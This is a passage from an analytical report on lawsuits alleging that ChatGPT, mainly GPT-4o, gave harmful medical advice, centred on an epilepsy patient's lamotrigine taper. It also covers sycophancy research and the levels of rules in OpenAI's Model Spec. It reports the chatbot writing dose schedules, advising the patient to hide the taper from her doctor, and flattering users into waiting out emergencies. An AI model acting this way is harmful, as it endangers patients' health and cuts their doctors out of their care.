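Later research suggests that milder sycophancy is common and that people tend to like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Cheng's team also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who either read about a personal conflict or discussed one of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies higher and were about 13% more inclined to use the model again. If a company trains on user satisfaction or tracks how often customers return, its measurements can therefore make harmful sycophancy look like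 a success. The experiments concerned personal conflicts rather than medicine, and people may be more willing to hear disagreement about a drug than about a friend.

*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested how GPT-4o and two competing models responded when simulated users disputed their answers, including answers to medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, and GPT-4o did so slightly less often than the others. Most of these changes were from a wrong answer to the correct one, but in about 15% of all cases the model changed to a wrong answer, which is a high rate for medical advice.

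WPXI reports that Schenk, the family's lawyer, blames ChatGPT's warm conversational design. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested a related idea in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They gave five models, including GPT-4o, extra training to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included medical questions. These models were also more likely to affirm users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad.

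This result gives Schenk's argument some support, since Wan was often worried when she wrote. But the researchers added the warmth themselves, and OpenAI may have produced GPT-4o's friendly style in another way that reduced accuracy less. A warm manner also doesn't have to come with bad advice, since a nurse can be kind and still tell a patient to go to the hospital.

Dependence is harder to study because lonely people may seek out chatbots. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, followed 981 people who used GPT-4o for four weeks. Participants who chose to use it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so they couldn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more. Wan's case fits both explanations,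 since her illness had already isolated her and her parents say she called them less once she had ChatGPT. OpenAI helped write the study, which appeared in March 2025, so it knew of the association ten months before her taper.

### Withdrawal, return and removal

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), quotes release notes from August 7 that list GPT-4o among the models being retired. Many users were upset, and a day later Sam Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (Willison, 2025). VentureBeat reported the following week that OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users and that Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

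OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to change their routines and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Continuing to offer GPT-4o was a reasonable response to paying customers, but OpenAI had just described the model as more sycophantic than its replacement. Fortune (2025) reported on August 27 that OpenAI said GPT-5 significantly improved on GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance.

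On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave final notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. By coincidence, Wan declined the test of her lamotrigine level the same day. OpenAI wrote that newer models now had the qualities GPT-4o's fans valued and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. It gave no safety reason. In the same post, the company promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Many users find such replies irritating, but cutting them carelessly would also remove some of the warnings that patients need.

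By January 2026, most people were using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's figures put GPT-4o's share of users at 0.1%. That may still have been hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If GPT-4o wrote Wan's plan, as her parents allege, she was probably paying for ChatGPT and had selected the older model or kept it from an earlier choice. OpenAI could argue that she preferred it to a safer default. Her parents could reply that a patient couldn't tell from a list of models which one was worse at recognizing a seizure.

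GPT-4o may not have written every reply. Cara describes it as the model Wan "largely" used. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI mentioned signs of acute distress, so a frightened message might have triggered the switch even if a calm discussion of tablets did not. The parties should be able to check, because the conversation file that users can download normally identifies the model behind each reply.

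Even a complete list of models would leave the cause uncertain. OpenAI has not published the reward signals or test results for the version of GPT-4o it was running in January 2026, and no public evidence connects any particular training decision to Wan's chats. Some of the replies look sycophantic. Cara reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT praised her refusal of the blood test as a "very robust avoidance strategy". A similar reply could result from poor medical knowledge or from the model following the tone of a long conversation. OpenAI's internal tests could help show which explanation is more likely, especially any that measured sycophancy in long chats about health.

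### OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit

凤凰网 has the fullest published version of spokesman Drew Pusateri's statement, though it is a Chinese paraphrase of the Times article and not his exact words. Besides expressing sympathy, 凤凰网 reports, he made these points:

- The case involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.
- Newer models are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention, asking for missing context and giving clear next steps.
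- OpenAI continually evaluates harmful answers and tests its models with clinicians.
- ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, but AI can help people understand health information, deal with insurance and a complicated medical system, and prepare for appointments.

The claim about availability is true of ChatGPT today but needs some qualification for the months after Wan's death. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customized chatbots until April 3, 2026. Developers could still reach it through the API, the service that lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. The wording "early version" may also mislead. GPT-4o was 20 months old when Wan began her taper, and OpenAI had much newer models, but it was still offering GPT-4o to subscribers.

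OpenAI gave nearly the same answer to an overdose lawsuit in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes a spokesperson who called that case heartbreaking and attributed the chats to an earlier version no longer available. Chatbot companies replace their models every few months, and lawsuits take longer than that to prepare, so the companies can truthfully say this about almost any case. The information helps current users judge their own risk, but it has little bearing on whether the product was safe when Wan used it.

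OpenAI has fairly strong evidence that its newer models are less sycophantic. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In a sample of real conversations, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI updated GPT-5 again two months later, and outside mental health experts judged that the new version gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

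OpenAI designed these tests and reported the results itself, and none of the tests covered stopping medication. Its later comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with doctors is more relevant to Pusateri's claims and supports them. The improvement is probably real, but much of it came before January 2026, so the same evidence helps the parents argue that OpenAI could have given Wan a safer model.

Independent tests have still found safety problems in the newer models. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of the emergencies. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports more recent figures from NOHARM, a study led by doctors and computer scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-5.5 did best of the models tested, but 8.9% of its responses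 had the potential to cause severe harm. The figure for the worst model, Llama 4 Maverick, was 24.5%.

Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in treating this as a measure of what the public gets from chatbots. The 100 cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and a panel of 29 doctors judged possible rather than actual outcomes for patients. Patients' own questions may be easier on average, though patients also leave out more and are less able to spot a bad answer. In the study's first version, from December 2025, the best models were safer than the generalist doctors who took the same test. About three quarters of the errors in that version came from something the model had left out. Omission was also a large part of the problem in Wan's final exchange.

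The nonprofit Common Sense Media reviewed OpenAI's safeguards for younger users and found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Wan was 31, so the teen version would not have applied to her, but the review is a reason not to assume that a newly announced protection works.

On the available evidence, a 2026 model would be more likely than GPT-4o to question Wan's plan at the start and to ask about seizures when she lost time. It is much less clear how reliably it would do so after a hundred worried messages.

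The last part of Pusateri's statement is the easiest to accept in general but the hardest to apply to this case. Wan did use ChatGPT for insurance and disability benefits, and it may have helped her a lot. She also used it to prepare for an appointment, which is on his list of good uses. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her before the January 29 visit not to mention the "Lam reduction plan". That advice would have been dangerous from anyone, even though helping someone prepare for an appointment is a suitable task for a chatbot.

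### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, its main new product for medical questions, on January 7, 2026, just before the taper, and opened it to a limited group of users at first. In this separate area of ChatGPT, people can connect medical records and data from health apps so that the answers take their history into account. OpenAI keeps these conversations apart from a user's other chats and promised not to use them to train its main models. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* covers it under a later name, Health in ChatGPT, and includes health and AI experts discussing its benefits and risks.

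Access to medical records could prevent some mistakes. A patient may forget to mention a diagnosis or misstate a dose, and a list of prescriptions would correct that. A record of Wan's seizures before and after she started lamotrigine would also have shown how well the drug was working. But she had already told ChatGPT about her epilepsy and her dose, so missing information was not the main reason its replies were poor.

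The records would also have been out of date, because her doctors didn't know about the taper. Her chart would still have listed 400 milligrams a day while she was taking much less. A chatbot that relied on the chart over the conversation could have misjudged her risk. Even if it detected the difference, it would still have needed to treat it as a danger. As described, ChatGPT Health brings information from the clinic to the chatbot but does not alert a patient's doctor when she reports stopping a drug. Many patients would object if it did so without their permission. Letting patients choose in advance to have a doctor or relative alerted would avoid that objection, though Wan might well have left the option switched off.

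## OpenAI's written rules on medical advice

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already had a rule against giving definitive medical advice when ChatGPT gave Wan doses and dates for stopping lamotrigine. Her parents argue that OpenAI chose to make the rule weak by letting users override it, while setting a hard limit for copyrighted text. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) puts this comparison in its subheading. The comparison is partly right about the Model Spec's text, but it focuses too much on how strong the rule was and too little on whether ChatGPT followed it.

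### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

The edition of the Model Spec in force during the taper dates from December 18, 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents its main addition, a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, quoted in SQ Magazine, said the edition also made "a few smaller edits and simplifications". The previous edition, dated October 27, is therefore a good guide to the rules for adults in January 2026, though a small edit could have changed a relevant passage.

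In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Businesses and people who build on the models, plus some of the Spec's defaults | Developers and OpenAI |
| User | The person chatting, plus some of the Spec's defaults | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
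| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Users and developers, even by implication |

A root rule cannot be overridden, while a default applies until someone with enough authority changes it. Guidelines are defaults that are very easy to change. For example, asking the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

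OpenAI gives the model's own earlier messages no authority and tells the model not to let them influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Under the Spec, the model's earlier approval of Wan's taper was therefore no reason to approve it again.

### Copyright and medical advice side by side

The copyright passage, "Respect creators and their rights", is at root level. It has one general sentence about respecting intellectual property while trying to be helpful, and the examples give the detail. In one example, a developer has told the model that it is a library assistant and may output any book in full, and a user asks for a children's story about four clever bunnies. The model should still refuse to provide the full text, then offer a summary or a character list.

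The medical passage, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", is a developer-level rule that also covers law and finance. The model should inform the user "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. In a good answer, the model explains that a drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, mentions other causes and says when to see a doctor. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule because it is a diagnosis.

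OpenAI therefore ranked copyright above medical advice, as the parents allege. The October text doesn't support their further claim, reported by Colliander, that a user could negotiate the medical rule away, because the rule is set at developer level and users rank below developers. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, where no outside business has added instructions, only OpenAI could have lifted the rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rule at developer level in the February 2025 edition too.

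The parents' lawyers could cite OpenAI's statement that the Spec treats user and developer messages "interchangeably" unless a conversation contains both. They could argue that Wan's messages therefore carried a developer's authority whenever no developer was present. This argument is weak because OpenAI's ranked list places the Spec's own developer-level passages above anything a user writes, and because it would leave the developer level with almost no purpose in ChatGPT.

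The parents might have a stronger argument under an older edition of the Model Spec. The first edition, from May 2024, was divided into objectives, rules and defaults. Respect for creators was a rule, and the passage on regulated advice was a default, which developers and users could change. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month. According to the October edition, a model should follow the edition used in its training and ignore later ones, but OpenAI has not disclosed which edition it used to train the version of GPT-4o that Wan was using. The parents' description may fit that model better than it fits the rules in force when Wan died.

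In a neighboring passage on mental health, OpenAI tells the model not to give unrealistic reassurance, normalize harmful behavior or recommend specific medication. This passage is at user level, so a user can override it with an explicit instruction. It could apply to parts of Wan's 2025 conversations about an antidepressant.

### The firm rule on physical harm

The comparison with copyright leaves out another root rule, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Under this rule, the model should avoid advice that "if improper could result in immediate physical harm", suggest precautions and acknowledge its lack of expertise. OpenAI's examples include a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and using a chainsaw for the first time.

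Whether the rule covers a 25-day taper depends on what "immediate" means. No single reduction was certain to hurt Wan at once, so OpenAI could argue the schedule fell outside the rule. It would be much harder to argue this about ChatGPT's replies to her lost time and confusion, because those symptoms could have been signs of a seizure, and another could have followed that night.

OpenAI can use this rule to show that it protected more than just publishers. But the rule also makes the chats look worse, because some of the replies appear to break an instruction that nobody was allowed to override. The company cannot easily say that it had not thought of medication errors, since the Spec's list of risks gives "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of a mistake a model might make.

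### Would the default have been enough?

If GPT-4o had followed the developer-level passage, it would not have given Wan her schedule. Under OpenAI's example, naming a likely diagnosis for dizziness goes too far, and a schedule of doses and dates for stopping an epilepsy drug goes much further. Advising her to keep quiet at an appointment is nearly the opposite of recommending professional help.

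The immigration advice to claim falsely that a doctor had ordered the taper probably also broke a root rule. The Spec forbids helping with illicit behavior, and in one example the model refuses to help a user copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. Hiding a dose from one's doctor is different because it is dangerous but not generally illegal.

The level of a rule determines who may override it. The published excerpts don't show Wan telling ChatGPT to drop its restrictions on medical advice. She said she didn't trust doctors and kept asking for timetables, and the model supplied them. If that is what happened, the model broke the rule even though no one had overridden it, and moving the rule to root level might not have made a difference.

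The parents' argument is stronger if a rule's rank affects how much work OpenAI puts into it. A company will plausibly write more training examples, run more tests and build more automatic filters for behavior it never permits than for behavior some customers may switch on. The Spec alone can't show whether OpenAI did this for copyright and not for medication, but the company's training and testing records could.

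OpenAI had a sensible reason to let developers change the medical rule. A hospital might want a tool that drafts treatment plans for its doctors to review. But OpenAI could have allowed this with a system-level rule, which it can vary between products but users and developers cannot change. It set its limits on erotica at that level. It could have barred personal medication schedules in the consumer app and allowed them in a hospital's product. The copyright rule also shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept inflexibility. A publisher that owns a book has as good a reason to lift the restriction on its text as a hospital has to lift the one on medical advice, but the publisher cannot do so because the copyright rule is set at the root level.

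### From the written rule to the model

OpenAI states in the October edition that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Training had to build the specified behavior into GPT-4o, which did not look up the relevant passage before each answer. The same training rewarded replies that users liked.

ChatGPT can break firm rules too. Respect for creators had been a rule in the Model Spec since May 2024, but in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. It is therefore doubtful that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material as firmly in practice as the parents assume.

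Copying is also easier to catch than bad medical advice. A filter can compare an answer with a database of known lyrics, but no database lists all bad medical advice, and the same sentence may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. This difficulty matters less for the replies in Wan's case, because a table of falling doses for a prescription drug is fairly easy to recognize, and so is a request to hide it from a doctor. OpenAI could have trained a separate program to flag both without having to judge medical advice in general.

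The length of Wan's conversations may have caused a problem that no ranking of rules would fix. OpenAI notes in the Spec that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The system then shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. Wan wrote in sessions that lasted for hours, so an early statement about her seizures might have been cut by the time she described a symptom. Whether this happened is unknown, though the replies about "coming off the drug" show that the model was still receiving information about the taper.

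### What a firm bar would take away

A root rule against all medical advice would stop ChatGPT from helping with many ordinary questions, such as what a blood result means, whether two cold remedies contain the same ingredient or what to do about a missed pill. Telling someone to go to the emergency room now is medical advice too, so a ban without exceptions could have blocked the reply Wan most needed. The rule would also conflict with OpenAI's commitment in the Spec to give people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information".

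OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing without offering any help as a failure. In its financial example, a user asks whether to buy a stock, and a reply that only explains that the model isn't a licensed adviser counts as a violation. This reflects a wider policy, set out when OpenAI announced an updated Spec in February 2025, of supporting free discussion of ideas, however controversial, while keeping limits on things like bomb-making instructions.

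A narrower rule could bar the model from choosing doses for someone who wants to stop a prescribed drug without the prescriber's involvement, and from helping to conceal the change, while still allowing everything in the dizziness example. The copyright rule works in much the same way, blocking the full text of a book but allowing a summary.

The narrow rule would still leave some people worse off. A man who has lost his insurance and has ten tablets left may stop taking them whatever anyone tells him, and reducing the dose gradually could be safer for him than taking the full dose until they run out. The model could warn him about stopping suddenly and suggest asking a pharmacist for an emergency supply, but it couldn't divide the ten tablets into a schedule. Wan, who had a neurologist, was not in this position.

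### The usage policies

OpenAI's usage policies govern how people use its products, not how its models behave. The policies forbid using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to Law360 reporting cited in the ABA Journal article *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. As written, this rule made Wan's use of the app a breach of its terms.

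OpenAI revised its rules on October 29, 2025, less than three months before the taper, prompting online rumors that ChatGPT would stop discussing medicine and law. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that the rumors were wrong. According to OpenAI's change log, the revision was meant to create a "universal set of policies" across its products. Earlier versions already contained similar warnings, though some did not mention a license. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's medical AI work, said that ChatGPT had never been meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand complex medical and legal topics.

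His explanation is credible, because changing what users may do does not retrain a model. The unified text did, however, extend the warning to ordinary users. Earlier wording had placed it among the rules for developers who build on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI may argue that Wan used ChatGPT in a way the company had prohibited. But the policy was a weak safeguard, because ChatGPT kept answering the kind of request that users had supposedly agreed not to make. A person who asks for a schedule and gets one within seconds has little reason to suspect that she has broken a rule.

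### A worked example

Suppose a woman with epilepsy writes that she takes an anti-seizure drug every day. She asks for a three-week schedule for stopping it and for advice on keeping this from her doctor. The rules would lead to these answers:

| Rule | What the model should answer |
|---|---|
| Regulated advice (developer level) | Explain the drug and the risks of reducing it, give no personal schedule and recommend talking to the prescriber |
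| Imminent harm (root level) | Warn that seizures may return, suggest precautions and urge immediate help if she reports a blackout |
| Mental health (user level, if the conversation concerns her mental health) | Decline to help with the secrecy and offer an alternative |
| Usage policies | No particular answer, because they restrict the user: she should involve a licensed professional |
| A bar as firm as the one on copyright (hypothetical) | Refuse the schedule whatever she or a developer says, but still explain the risks |

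The Spec has no example about hiding a change of medication. In the closest example, a user asks how to starve herself without other people noticing. The model should respond with sympathy, explain that starvation and secrecy are unhealthy and offer to suggest something else.

Together, the existing rules would lead to much the same answer as a firm ban. The model would decline to write the schedule or a cover story, tell her why her doctor needs to know, and perhaps offer to draft a message about the side effects that made her want to stop. If she replied that her doctor cared only about avoiding blame, the answer should stay the same, because a user's message can't override a developer-level rule.

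The levels matter when, for example, a clinic builds its own app and instructs the model to guide patients through a taper that a neurologist has approved. OpenAI's developer-level rule allows this, but a root-level rule would prohibit it unless OpenAI wrote an exception. The Spec already has such an exception for restricted content, which lets the model translate or reformat text that the user supplies as long as it adds nothing forbidden. A similar exception for medication would let the model turn a doctor's written taper into a calendar without choosing any doses itself.

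## Other cases of harm blamed on chatbot medical advice

Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT's replies helped their daughter stop a drug she needed, then encouraged her to wait out symptoms that called for a doctor. Other ChatGPT users have reported one or the other kind of advice, with outcomes ranging from a delayed diagnosis to death. Three of them, or their families, have sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and no court has ruled on their allegations. Doctors have described a few more cases in medical journals.

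### Advice to take or stop a drug

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on May 12, 2026. Bloomberg Law, citing their complaint, reports that he started using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework, computer problems and celebrity gossip. When he first asked about drugs, the chatbot refused to help. The parents allege that this changed in 2024 with GPT-4o, which suggested drugs to suit the experience he wanted and offered to make playlists to go with it. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that the app also saved details of his drug use in its memory and used them to personalize its suggestions.

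On the day of the overdose, Nelson was nauseous from kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects. ChatGPT allegedly recommended Xanax, a prescription sedative, for the nausea and said he could add Benadryl, an allergy medicine that causes drowsiness. The family's lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that the chatbot gave him a lethal dose without being asked. According to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*, it also told him to go to a "dark, quiet room" and never encouraged him to get medical help. His mother found him the next day.

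The lawyers say Nelson died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which together can slow breathing until it stops. The advice they describe doesn't mention alcohol. If Nelson hadn't told ChatGPT he was drinking, OpenAI could argue that the chatbot lacked a crucial fact, though kratom and Xanax are dangerous together even without alcohol. The link between advice and death is still more direct than in Wan's case, because ChatGPT had allegedly just recommended one of the drugs that killed Nelson.

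David Rosenthal's case, like Wan's, involves a prescribed drug. Rosenthal, 39, says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him doses and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* of October 16, 2026. Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), a Turkish report on the complaint, adds that he had a history of attention deficit and depression. He began using the app in June 2025 to write poetry and allegedly became dependent on it. The chatbot allegedly gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop a mood stabilizer, and he later spent weeks in the hospital. The Turkish article is a weaker source than CBS News, and the two differ on at least one detail, since it places him in San Francisco while CBS News calls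 him a Washington man. The model was probably GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default that summer.

Stopping a mood stabilizer can bring on a mental health crisis, but the crisis may have come first. Someone who is becoming manic may write for hours, feel that he no longer needs medication and look for anyone who agrees. In that case, ChatGPT's alleged support could still have made things worse, but it wouldn't have started the illness. Dated chats and medical records might show whether his mood or his medication changed first.

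### Advice to wait at home

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He had survived a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes enough of GPT-4o's replies that readers can follow the advice almost week by week.

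Winters had years of bowel and pelvic trouble and felt that his doctors had largely dismissed it. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, the reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. Such disclaimers became rarer as he used the app more, and by March 2025 ChatGPT was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

On June 8, 2025, he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency medical staff examined him and found him stable. ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner. Two days later he was too dizzy to stand and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between himself and the chair, and it explained how to scoot back to the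 chair.

People at his church told him he was crazy not to go to the hospital. ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave" and said most people didn't understand it. In another exchange, it suggested his condition would count as serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes. Hours before the embolism, he reported tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a deep vein, and the chatbot described it as "not something dangerous". He called 911 on the morning of July 13, five weeks after the sermon.

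His doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he was moving so little, which links it directly to the advice to stay in the recliner. They also said that smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier symptoms at home. If they caused the first dizzy spells, he was already ill before ChatGPT wrote the plan, and the chatbot would have missed an existing emergency and made it worse rather than caused it. OpenAI will surely mention that the emergency staff who saw him on June 8 may have missed it too, but they saw him only once, while ChatGPT had five weeks of worsening symptoms to go on.

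Ten weeks before the Wan suit, Nelson's parents claimed that a general-purpose chatbot had given harmful medical advice. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* nevertheless describes the Wan suit as reportedly the first to make that claim.

### Cases reported by doctors

The best-known medical case report appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide bought online. Doctors treated epilepsy with bromide in the 19th century, but it builds up in the body and can cause confusion and hallucinations. After three months on bromide, the man went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. His blood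 contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered after about three weeks in the hospital.

The doctors never saw his conversation but thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among the answers. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and applied it to food.

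A 2024 report by Jonathan Saenger and colleagues in the journal *Wiener klinische Wochenschrift* describes a man who developed double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it. He got a falsely reassuring explanation and put off going to the hospital. He had suffered a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke.

In their case report, Eichenberger and her colleagues could prove bromide poisoning with a blood test and had no money at stake, but they had only the patient's word for what ChatGPT wrote. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits, by contrast, can produce the chatbot's replies, but whether those replies caused the harm is disputed, and a great deal of money depends on the answer.

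### How the cases compare with Wan's

In this table, the descriptions of advice and concealment in the four lawsuits are allegations.

| Case | Substance | Advice to act or wait | Concealment from doctors | Medical finding on cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | Prescribed anti-seizure drug | Both: stop the drug, then wait out the symptoms | Yes, with ChatGPT's encouragement | SUDEP, with no reported finding on the taper's role |
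| Nelson | Recreational kratom, plus Xanax for nausea | Act: combine the drugs | None reported | Alcohol, Xanax and kratom, according to the family's lawyers |
| Winters | Mainly none, though ChatGPT also advised on supplements and prescription drugs | Wait: stay in the recliner | None reported; he told hospital doctors about ChatGPT | Embolism from lack of movement |
| Rosenthal | Prescribed mood stabilizer | Act: stop the drug | None reported | None reported |
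| Bromide patient | Sodium bromide in place of salt | Act, if he read the answer as dietary advice | He did not mention the bromide at first | Bromide poisoning, confirmed by a blood test |

Wan's case stands out because ChatGPT allegedly advised her to keep a plan from her doctor. Winters's chats are the most similar. According to Tech Justice Law, the day after his embolism ChatGPT encouraged him to avoid the rehabilitation program his doctors had recommended. When he wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it replied that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

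ChatGPT also gave the two patients very similar explanations of their symptoms. It told Winters that his dizziness was his nervous system recalibrating itself, and it told Wan that the pain in her head was her brain rebuilding itself. The patients had unrelated illnesses, used different languages and got these answers about seven months apart, so Wan's final exchange is unlikely to have been a fluke.

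In three of the cases, the chatbot became less cautious. This took hours in Wan's case, while its disclaimers to Winters became less frequent over months. Nelson's parents say it stopped refusing when OpenAI introduced a new model. A long conversation could explain the change in Wan's case but not one that came with a new model, so the same failure may have more than one cause, and a fix for long chats might not have helped Nelson.

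Some of the resemblance between these cases comes from the lawyers. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, and lawyers choose clients whose stories fit a legal theory. They also reuse text from earlier filings, which is probably why the Winters complaint alleges a "fatal injury" in California, although Winters is alive and lives in Florida. Wan's parents have a different law firm, and reporters have read her chats, so her case is a more independent example of the pattern.

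OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* asks people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant factors and circumstances. This is a fair warning about any complaint, and the emergency staff's assessment of Winters, which his lawyers did include, shows how much one such fact can matter. But it is hard to imagine an earlier message that would make some of the quoted replies sensible, such as the advice that a man who cannot stand up should wait for eight more episodes.

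### The number of lawsuits

Medical advice is a small part of the litigation over ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases to be coordinated. The cases accused the chatbot of causing mental health problems and driving some users to suicide. One was the case of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager. By December 1, the number of coordinated suits had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

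The full total is higher. Eight states filed separate suits on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That makes at least 43 suits, not counting private cases outside the Californian proceeding, so a total above 50 is plausible.

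The number of cases is a poor measure of the evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Their suits are closer to one set of allegations filed eight times than to eight separate investigations. The rise from 13 coordinated cases to 33 in ten months also doesn't mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous, since publicity about the first suits helps other families recognize a possible claim and find a lawyer.

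GPT-4o's frequent appearance in the suits needs similarly careful interpretation. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as arising from that model, so a case about another model would be less likely to be among them. GPT-4o was also the model most people used when Nelson and Winters were harmed. The tests of health advice are better evidence than the suits that it was worse than its successors.

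Unlike most of the people in these cases, Wan had no reported wish to harm herself. Safeguards that look for suicidal language could miss a calm question about tablets even if they worked perfectly. After Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT's safeguards were designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help, Insurance Journal reports. For someone like Wan, the safe handling of harmful requests matters most, and it works only if the model recognizes that the request is harmful.

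### How often does this happen?

A series of cases can show that a failure occurs and what form it takes. Drug regulators use reports of suspected side effects in much the same way. A few similar reports can justify an investigation, but regulators can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people took the drug and how many cases of harm went unreported.

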